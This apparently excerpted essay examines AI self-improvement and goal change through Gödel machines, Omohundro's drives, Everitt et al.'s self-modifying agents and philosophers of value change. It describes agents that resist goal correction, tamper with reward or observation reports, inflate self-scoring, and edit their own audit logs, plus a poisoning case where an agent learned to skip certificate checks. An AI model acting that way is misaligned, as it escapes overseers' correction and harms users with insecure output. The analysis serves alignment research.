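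Suppose a checker could always tell whether a new chess program would beat the current version. To learn whether some other program M ever finishes, we could write a chess program that runs M first and then plays well enough to beat the current version. If M never finishes, the chess program never makes a move, so it can't win. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether M finishes, which would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such checker can exist.

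The same construction works with poker or essay-writing in place of chess, so a system can't avoid the theorem by switching between such measures. It can avoid the theorem by adopting a measure that every program passes, but then the check is easy and pointless.

A more useful approach is to put a time limit on the test. If the program forfeits the game when it takes more than a minute over a move, the checker can play a thousand games and count the wins. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, similarly points out that Rice's theorem is about infinite ranges of inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime will meet only a limited number of events. A system also needs to assess only the versions it designs itself, and Yampolskiy notes that a designer with a specific goal can avoid the problem because the theorem is about arbitrary programs.

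### Proving each improvement

The Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it, starts with a program that has one part for working on the machine's tasks and another for searching for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function *u*. In Schmidhuber's standard version, *u* is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

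The machine looks for a rewrite together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep running the present program).

When it finds such a proof, it switches. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

The present program would go on searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose the machine would earn 100 unchanged and 110 with a certain rewrite, but an average of 115 if it kept searching. The target theorem is then false, so the machine doesn't make the rewrite. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is that, for any formally stated utility function and consistent axioms, every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal". He means that switching has a higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The rewritten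 program need not be the best possible, because a modest gain now can be worth more than a long search for a large gain.

Consistent axioms can still be false. If the machine's axioms wrongly describe a cliff as solid ground, it may correctly deduce that walking across is its best move. Schmidhuber allows for uncertainty by including axioms about probabilities, but the proofs are reliable only if those axioms are accurate.

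The theorem takes its measure from *u* and holds for any *u*, so it gives no reason to prefer one measure over another. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which a Gödel machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as fast as it can. There, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. This change is optimal under *u*, but an observer measuring intelligence would record a collapse. The machine could not reverse the change, because it could no longer prove that any further change was useful.

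### Rewriting the utility function

A Gödel machine may rewrite even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the rewrite is better according to the current one. Suppose the current function, *u*, adds up the machine's winnings from chess and poker, and the machine considers a new function that counts only chess. To adopt it, the machine must prove that following the new function will increase its total winnings from both games. This could be true if the machine loses money at poker, or if working out its poker prospects takes time that it could spend winning at chess. A function that awarded 1,000 points for every idle second would fail this test, because an idle machine wins nothing at either game.

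The proof must also account for the change's consequences. If replacing *u* with a second function is likely to lead to a third, the proof must show that the whole sequence is better by the original *u*. The system that gained on tasks B, C and A in turn and ended where it started judged each step only by its newest goal. A Gödel machine with sound axioms would not start such a cycle expecting to gain from it, because it would compare the end with the beginning on the same scale.

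This safeguard makes the machine ignore some changes that would help it, because any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. In practice it will ignore many more, because it has limited time to look for proofs. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. That underrates testing, since engineers routinely keep changes that perform well without proving anything about them. Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* worked similarly, periodically undoing any self-modification that had not been followed by faster reward over the learner's lifetime so far.

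Yampolskiy raises another limit on proofs, Löb's theorem, according to which a sufficiently powerful formal system can't assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. A machine designed to rely on a successor's proofs may therefore be unable to prove that everything the successor proves is true. The theorem doesn't refer to goals, so a machine can't get around it by adopting a new goal.

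If the machine could change *u* without first proving anything by the old *u*, it could adopt a function that scores each version by its position in the sequence, so that the fifth version scores 5 and the sixth scores 6. A proof that the next rewrite raises utility would then take one line. The machine would no longer have to pass over changes for lack of a proof, because it could prove any change useful. But it would lose the guarantee that its changes bring in more of the reward its designers built it to pursue. The success-story algorithm would fail in the same way if the learner could inflate its own rewards, because every change would seem to be followed by faster reward.

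Some proofs would remain valid under many changes of *u*. Schmidhuber mentions a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes negligible time to carry out. The machine can prove that this rewrite is worthwhile without calculating its exact value. The same proof would work for almost any *u* that rewards doing something useful with the time saved, but not for one that rewards slowness.

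### A guarantee with a fixed target

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, proves a positive result that depends just as heavily on its measure. He considers a finite set of programs that write programs, each producing the others with fixed probabilities. One program is the target, and every other program's score is the average number of steps the system will need to reach the target from there. The system adopts a new program only if it has a lower score.

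Wang works through an example with four programs in which program 1 is the target. The last column below shows the results of his method for the same programs with program 4 as the target.

| Program | What it produces | Steps to program 1 | Steps to program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Itself 97% of the time, each of the others 1% | 0 | 37.3 |
| 2 | Program 1 75% of the time, program 3 25% | 1.3 | 8 |
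| 3 | Each of the four programs 25% of the time | 2.7 | 4 |
| 4 | Program 2 58% of the time, itself 42% | 3.1 | 0 |

Changing the target reverses the order. A system that has gone from program 4 to program 2 to program 1 has improved at every step and reached the best program in the set. If it then adopts program 4 as its target, its current program becomes the worst in the set, although no program has changed. By switching targets each time it reaches one, it could move between programs 1 and 4 forever and report progress at every step.

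With the target held fixed, Wang's method reached it in all 100 simulated runs on about a million randomly generated programs. In other simulations, the average number of steps grew only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. But Wang notes that calculating the scores takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. Almost all the computation goes into calculating the measure, and a system that changed its target would have to repeat it.

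### Which results survive

The table sorts the results by what happens when a closed system can change its own measure.

| Result | What it depends on | After a change of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mahoney's bound on complexity | Each version computes the next without outside information or chance | Still holds, and covers the goals too |
| Limit on solving the halting problem | The solver's complexity | Still holds |
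| Rice's theorem | A nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs do | Still holds, unless the new measure is trivial or limits the test |
| "Better programs are more complex" | A measure on which high scores need complexity | Irrelevant to improvement on other measures |
| "The old program could already do it" | A measure with unlimited time | Irrelevant if time counts |
| Gödel machine's optimality | The utility function in its code | Lost, unless the old function approves the change |
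| Wang's route to the best program | A fixed target | Lost |

Physical limits on speed, memory and energy, which Yampolskiy also discusses, still hold whatever goal a system chooses. For example, it can't send a signal faster than light.

Limits on a single task are different, because a system can have good reasons to switch tasks. Yampolskiy points out that checkers has a complete solution, so a program that plays it perfectly can't improve at it. The program can improve again if it takes up chess. Similarly, no-free-lunch theorems constrain a system less if its goals involve only a few of the problems that the theorems average over. To tell whether a program has gotten past a real limit or just abandoned a hard task, an observer has to check what it can do on the new task that it couldn't do before.

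The guarantees are lost only if the measure can change without restriction. The Gödel machine keeps its guarantee by using the old function to evaluate the new one. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps a weaker guarantee for its evaluators, because each change of test can shift their scores by only a limited amount. The program that scores each version by its place in the sequence has neither restriction, so it can report a gain after any change, including one that deletes its ability to play chess.

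## When a change of goals is itself an improvement

The Gödel machine can adopt a new goal only as a way of serving the old one. People don't usually treat their goals this way. A woman who at fifteen wanted to be famous and at forty wants to be a good nurse may think the change was good for her, although it didn't help her become famous.

Whether a change of goals is an improvement depends on the standard. An observer could judge it by the old goal, the new goal, or both, or by how the person moved from one to the other.

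### Judging by the old goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their utility functions from modification, unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. The transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. The agent then works against its original goal. An agent that could foresee this would ignore the arsonist. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, since an agent that wants something now will usually get more of it if its future self still wants it.

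Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that rewards changing that function. It might save memory by deleting parts of the function that it expects never to use. And it might change its goals to influence someone else, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman.

Suppose a trading program values only its stock of goods. A thief steals 100 units whenever he expects no reprisal. A reprisal would cost the program 20 units and recover nothing, so the program never retaliates, and the thief knows it. If the program rewrites its utility function to put a value on revenge and shows him the new code, he may steal only one time in ten. The average loss then falls from 100 units to 12, including the cost of reprisals. The rewrite is an improvement by the original goal, even though it adds a new one.

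Judging a change of goals by the old goal works well for ruling out pointless wandering. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. She could pay for one trip after another without ever being better off by her own values. The system that gained on tasks B, C and A in turn and ended where it started had a similar problem across several versions.

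### How an agent values its future

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent scores its future by the goals it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when that assumption fails. Their agent acts in steps, and at each step it can replace its utility function or its policy, the rule that picks its actions. Let uₜ be the utility function at step t, with scores between 0 and 1, and let hₜ be everything that has happened by the end of step t. As before, γ is the discount on later scores.

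A *hedonistic* agent maximises the expected value of

uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

It scores each moment by whatever function it will have by then. A *realistic* agent maximises the expected value of

uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

This agent scores the whole future by its present function and takes into account that a modified agent would act differently. An *ignorant* agent scores the future the same way but predicts its later actions as if no modification could affect them.

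Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. If the agent types a certain command instead of a move, its utility function changes to return 1 whatever happens. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. Measured by the original function, the agent would average 0.5 a step if it left the function alone, and 0.1 if it changed the function and then played carelessly.

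| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps playing |

The hedonistic agent expects the highest possible total because it gives every later step a score of 1. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as well as before, so it sees nothing to gain or lose and may damage itself by accident.

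Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its first utility function, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by that function in the situations the agent actually reaches. For example, if a new policy would do worse after an observation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, adopting it would slightly lower the agent's expected total utility, so the agent keeps its present policy. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

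The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and Everitt and colleagues propose relaxing this assumption as a next step. They also measure performance by the agent's first utility function, assuming that it captures what the designers want. The theorem therefore shows how an agent can keep a goal, but not whether the goal is worth keeping.

An agent that keeps its goal may still not pursue it in the way its designers intended. The realistic chess agent, for example, might tamper with the program that reports its wins. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this danger by imagining a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. By their calculation, a reward-seeking agent that expects to earn an average reward of *r* without the box will use it, at the latest, once its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 −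 *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. Of the four kinds of agents they consider, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because faked observations teach it little. Their arguments are less formal than proofs, but they show how an agent could defeat the purpose of its goal without changing the goal.

### What the old goal can't teach

Everitt and colleagues list several drawbacks of realistic agents. If designers specify the goal wrongly, the agent will resist correction. If they intend the utility function to change as the agent learns, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually reduces reward.

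Suppose a hospital wants an agent that helps patients recover but gives it the goal of emptying beds. Correcting the goal would leave more beds full, so the correction is a loss by the old goal. The hospital could have avoided this by giving the agent a goal whose content it has to find out, such as "do whatever the doctors would approve". The agent could then switch from emptying beds to helping patients recover, and the change would be a gain by the goal it had all along.

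That is a real advantage, and it covers much of what people call changing their minds. But the agent has only learned how to serve a goal it already had. If doctors' approval is the wrong thing to aim at, the agent can't learn that, because any evidence would count only as far as the doctors approved of it. Judged by the old goal, no change of ultimate goal can count as learning what is worth wanting.

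### The Simpleton Gambit

An agent may also damage itself in pursuit of a goal that never changes. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) consider whether agents patterned on AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, would modify themselves to their own detriment. They test this with an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than it could any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action.

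If the agent earns a reward of 0.5 a step with a discount factor γ of 0.9, its future is worth 5. An offer of 1 a step forever is worth 10, so an agent that maximises reward accepts. This is the right decision by the agent's own goal, but an observer who measured what the agent could do would record a disastrous result.

The danger is greater if the agent may be wrong about the offer. Suppose it is 60% sure that the reward is real, and that a simpleton would otherwise earn nothing. Accepting has an expected value of 6, so the agent still accepts, but it has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing and being unable to reverse the change.

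The chess agent's command changed the goal, whereas the agent that accepts the gambit keeps its goal and gives up its abilities. So we can't rely on a system's goal to keep it capable, unless the goal itself requires ability.

### Judging by the new goal

The best case for judging by the new goal is a person who grew up despising foreigners and has stopped. She has become weak by her old standard, but she has good reason to ignore that standard because it was part of what was wrong with her. She is also the one who has to live with the result.

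But the book-burning agent could defend its change in the same way, since that change is also a gain by its new goal and also worse by its old standard. After almost any change of goal, the system will tend to do better by the new goal than its predecessor did, because it now works for that goal.

Suppose a program scores 80 at chess and 50 at poker. It gives up chess for poker, and after practice it scores 50 at chess and 80 at poker. Judged by its new goal, it has gained 30 points. If it had started at 50 in chess and 80 in poker and made the opposite switch, it would also have gained 30 points by its new goal. The triviality argument therefore applies to changes of goal too, because a test that favours both a change and its exact reversal can't show that either was an improvement.

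The test doesn't approve every change. A program can end up worse at its new goal than it was before the change. The way it acquired the goal can also be wrong by the goal's own standard, as when a program that cheated to pass a check ends up valuing honesty. And if the new utility function always returns 1, the old version scores as well as the new one, so even the hedonistic chess agent has not improved by its new goal. These cases are fairly rare, however, and a system that aimed to pass the test could avoid them.

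### Requiring both

An observer could require that a change of goals be a gain by both the old goal and the new one. This test rules out the book-burner, and it allows the trading program's commitment to revenge if the program also does better by its new goal. It also rules out the woman who stopped despising foreigners, because her change is not a gain by her old goal.

Surprisingly, the test doesn't prevent cycles. The versions below score from 1 to 3 on tasks A, B and C.

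| Version | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The system starts as X with goal A. It becomes Y and takes up goal B, gaining a point on both A and B. It then becomes Z and takes up goal C, gaining a point on both B and C. Finally it becomes X again and takes up A, gaining a point on both C and A. Every step is a gain by both the old goal and the new one, but the system ends up where it began. These are the same three sets of scores that formed a cycle in the earlier example.

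A realistic agent would avoid the cycle by using its first goal to score its last version, as a Gödel machine would. But the agent could then never accept a change that scored worse by that first goal.

### Taylor on transitions

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor looks for a way to settle disputes between sides that don't share a standard. He reports that whenever a class discusses moral disagreement, someone soon asks for "criteria", meaning considerations that both sides have to accept and that are sufficient to show which side is right. When the disagreement is deep enough, no consideration meets both conditions. A change of goals raises the same problem. Either goal could settle whether the change was a gain, but the system accepts the old goal only before the change and the new one only after it.

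Taylor answers that reasoning doesn't need criteria of this kind. He draws on Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that one scientific view can be rationally superior to another even without them. People can convincingly explain the move from Aristotle's physics to Galileo's as a gain in understanding, but nobody can make an equally convincing case that the reverse move would be a gain. They can judge between the two theories by comparing these accounts of the change.

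Suppose a collector wants to own as many books as possible, and later comes to want to read good books well. By his old goal, giving away 900 of his 1,000 books is a disaster. But he can explain why owning books had seemed worthwhile, since he needed them in order to read, and why each purchase slightly disappointed him, which he had noticed while he was still collecting. A reader who became a hoarder would struggle to name a disappointment in reading that hoarding had fixed. The agent that the arsonist converted has no such explanation either. Its new goal gives it a reason to burn books but does not show that loving them was a mistake.

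An obvious objection is that converts can always explain why their change was an improvement. A cult member can describe at length how blind she used to be, though people who don't share her new views find her story unconvincing. Taylor would reply with his general model of moral argument, which starts from what the other person already accepts and tries to remove confusion. He observes that even people who defend mass murder seldom attack the ban on killing. They claim instead that their victims are not really human, or are a mortal danger, and these claims can be refuted. By this test, the cult member's story must rest on things she accepted before she joined. The collector's story passes because he had already noticed his disappointment. If the old and new outlooks have nothing in common, the test gives no answer, which seems better than giving a wrong one.

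Taylor also explains why some changes of goal don't need to be judged better or worse. Someone who stops wanting a strawberry ice cream after lunch has no further reason to get one, but someone who stops caring whether other people suffer has lost something, whatever she now wants. Taylor uses addiction to smoking to point out that being unable to give up a desire doesn't make it worth having. Similarly, an agent's resistance to changing its goal is no evidence that the goal is good.

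### Kuhn on changing the problems

Taylor is responding partly to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists work within a *paradigm*, a shared way of doing research that shapes which problems they take up and what they accept as solutions. A scientific revolution replaces the paradigm and some of its problems and standards. Scientists on each side can then do well by their own standards and badly by the other side's.

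Kuhn noticed that this makes progress look suspiciously easy. The winners train the next generation and write its textbooks, and they are unlikely to describe their victory as a step backwards, because they judge the change by the new goal. But he thought that scientists are reluctant to accept a new paradigm unless it seems to solve a recognised problem that could not be solved any other way, and promises to keep much of science's existing problem-solving ability. Both conditions refer to the old paradigm, but a new paradigm can meet them without satisfying all the old standards.

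A critic can object that science sometimes loses explanations when its theories change. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and they explained the resemblance among metals by saying that all metals contain it. This explanation disappeared when Lavoisier's chemistry replaced theirs. Kuhn discusses the case himself, and he claims only that the number of solved problems and the precision of the solutions tend to grow overall. PowerPlay keeps every solution it has ever accepted, so it would have rejected Lavoisier's chemistry for losing the earlier explanation.

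The word "overall" is the weak point, because someone has to decide how much the lost explanation mattered. But Kuhn's first condition can identify a system that changes its goal merely to escape a hard task, because such a change solves no problem the system had already recognised.

### Callard and Pettigrew on future values

Kuhn's scientists can recognise the outstanding problem before they change paradigms. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who are working toward a value they don't yet fully grasp. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. If she already appreciated it, she wouldn't need the class for that. If she saw nothing in it, she would have no reason to go, except perhaps for the grade.

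Callard answers that the student acts on what she calls a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value and that the person acting on it knows is incomplete. The student treats her boredom during a symphony as a shortcoming in herself, not as evidence against the symphony. An ambitious person, by contrast, pursues something whose value she believes she already understands, such as money.

One objection is that if the student's new value follows from her old ones, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, the change happens to her and she can't take credit for it. Callard replies that the authority lies with the later self, who sets the standard that the earlier self works to meet. So a change need not serve the old goal to count as an improvement. But the change isn't judged purely by the new goal either, because the student has to hold herself to the standard before she has reached it,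 and she may fail.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats changing values as a problem in decision theory. Pettigrew compares a person who expects her values to change to a group whose members disagree, and proposes that she combine the utility functions of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average. For example, a woman choosing between chess and poker as a hobby, who knows she will come to prefer poker, would include that future preference in the average.

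| Self | Weight | Value of chess | Value of poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
| Present | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| Future | 0.3 | 10 | 90 |
| Weighted average | | 49 | 56 |

Poker wins, although her past and present selves both prefer chess. If her present self had a weight of 0.6 and her future self a weight of 0.2, chess would win by 54 to 52.

Some readers will object that past selves should have no say because they are gone and can no longer be pleased or disappointed. Pettigrew answers that past selves often made sacrifices that benefit the present self, and that this can give their preferences some claim. If the woman spent years of evenings learning chess openings, for example, she may owe that earlier self something. His proposal gives weight to the preferences of each stage of a life but lets no single stage block a decision. It doesn't establish whether the new values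 are wiser, however, and the answer can depend on weights that different people might reasonably set differently.

### What a program would have to record

An observer could apply several of these tests to a program, but only with records that begin before the change, and most systems don't yet keep them.

| Test | What to save | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old goal | The old scoring function, both versions of the program, and observations recorded where the program can't alter them | The old function was wrong from the start |
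| New goal | The new scoring function and both versions | Nearly every change passes |
| Both goals, or a weighted average | Both functions, on a common scale, with any weights fixed beforehand | The program inflates the scale of its new function |
| Transition | Failures noted under the old goal, and the reason for the change, both written before the change | The program invents the failures or the reason |

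The problem of scale is more serious for a program that can rewrite its scoring function than for a person. In the example above, a future self that multiplied all its scores by ten would determine the result almost by itself, even with a weight of 0.05.

The transition test has a rough counterpart in software. An observer could start some copies of a program with the old goal and others with the new one, give them all the same experience, and see which copies change their goals and why. If nine in ten copies switched from emptying beds to curing patients, and almost none switched the other way, that would be some evidence that the change is an improvement, but not proof, because a bias in the underlying model could push every copy in the same direction. The observer would still have to read the stated reasons and check that the failures cited in them really happened.

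A-Evolve-Training, the system that stopped relying on its internal score when results on an external target stopped improving, comes close to passing. A failure was on record before the change, and it explained why the internal score had been misleading. No such failure would have supported a change back to relying on that score. But the external target stayed the same throughout, so the system changed how it measured success, not its ultimate purpose.

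A record of an agent's reasons for changing can mislead if the evidence behind those reasons is bad. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system in which an agent can rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. The researchers planted tasks that used untrustworthy security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on clean ones. A log could have recorded a good reason for the change, that checking certificates got in the way of the tasks, so an observer would also have had to examine the tasks to find the problem.

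Reviewers also need to see what changed and why the system accepted it. Pu and colleagues warn that a system may undermine this if it can modify its own auditing or rollback procedures. Yampolskiy reports Hugo de Garis's related worry that no higher-level module judges the structures at the top of a self-improving system. The log of goal changes therefore has to be kept where the system can't edit it.

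Callard's account is the hardest to apply to programs. A program with an explicit utility function has no half-grasped value to work toward, because the function already gives every outcome a score. A program learning a teacher's standard comes a little closer to fitting the account. An observer could record whether it treats its disagreements with the teacher as its own mistakes, and whether it later explains them without the teacher's help. But the same record would fit a program that had only learned to agree with the teacher, and nobody has proposed a test to distinguish the two.
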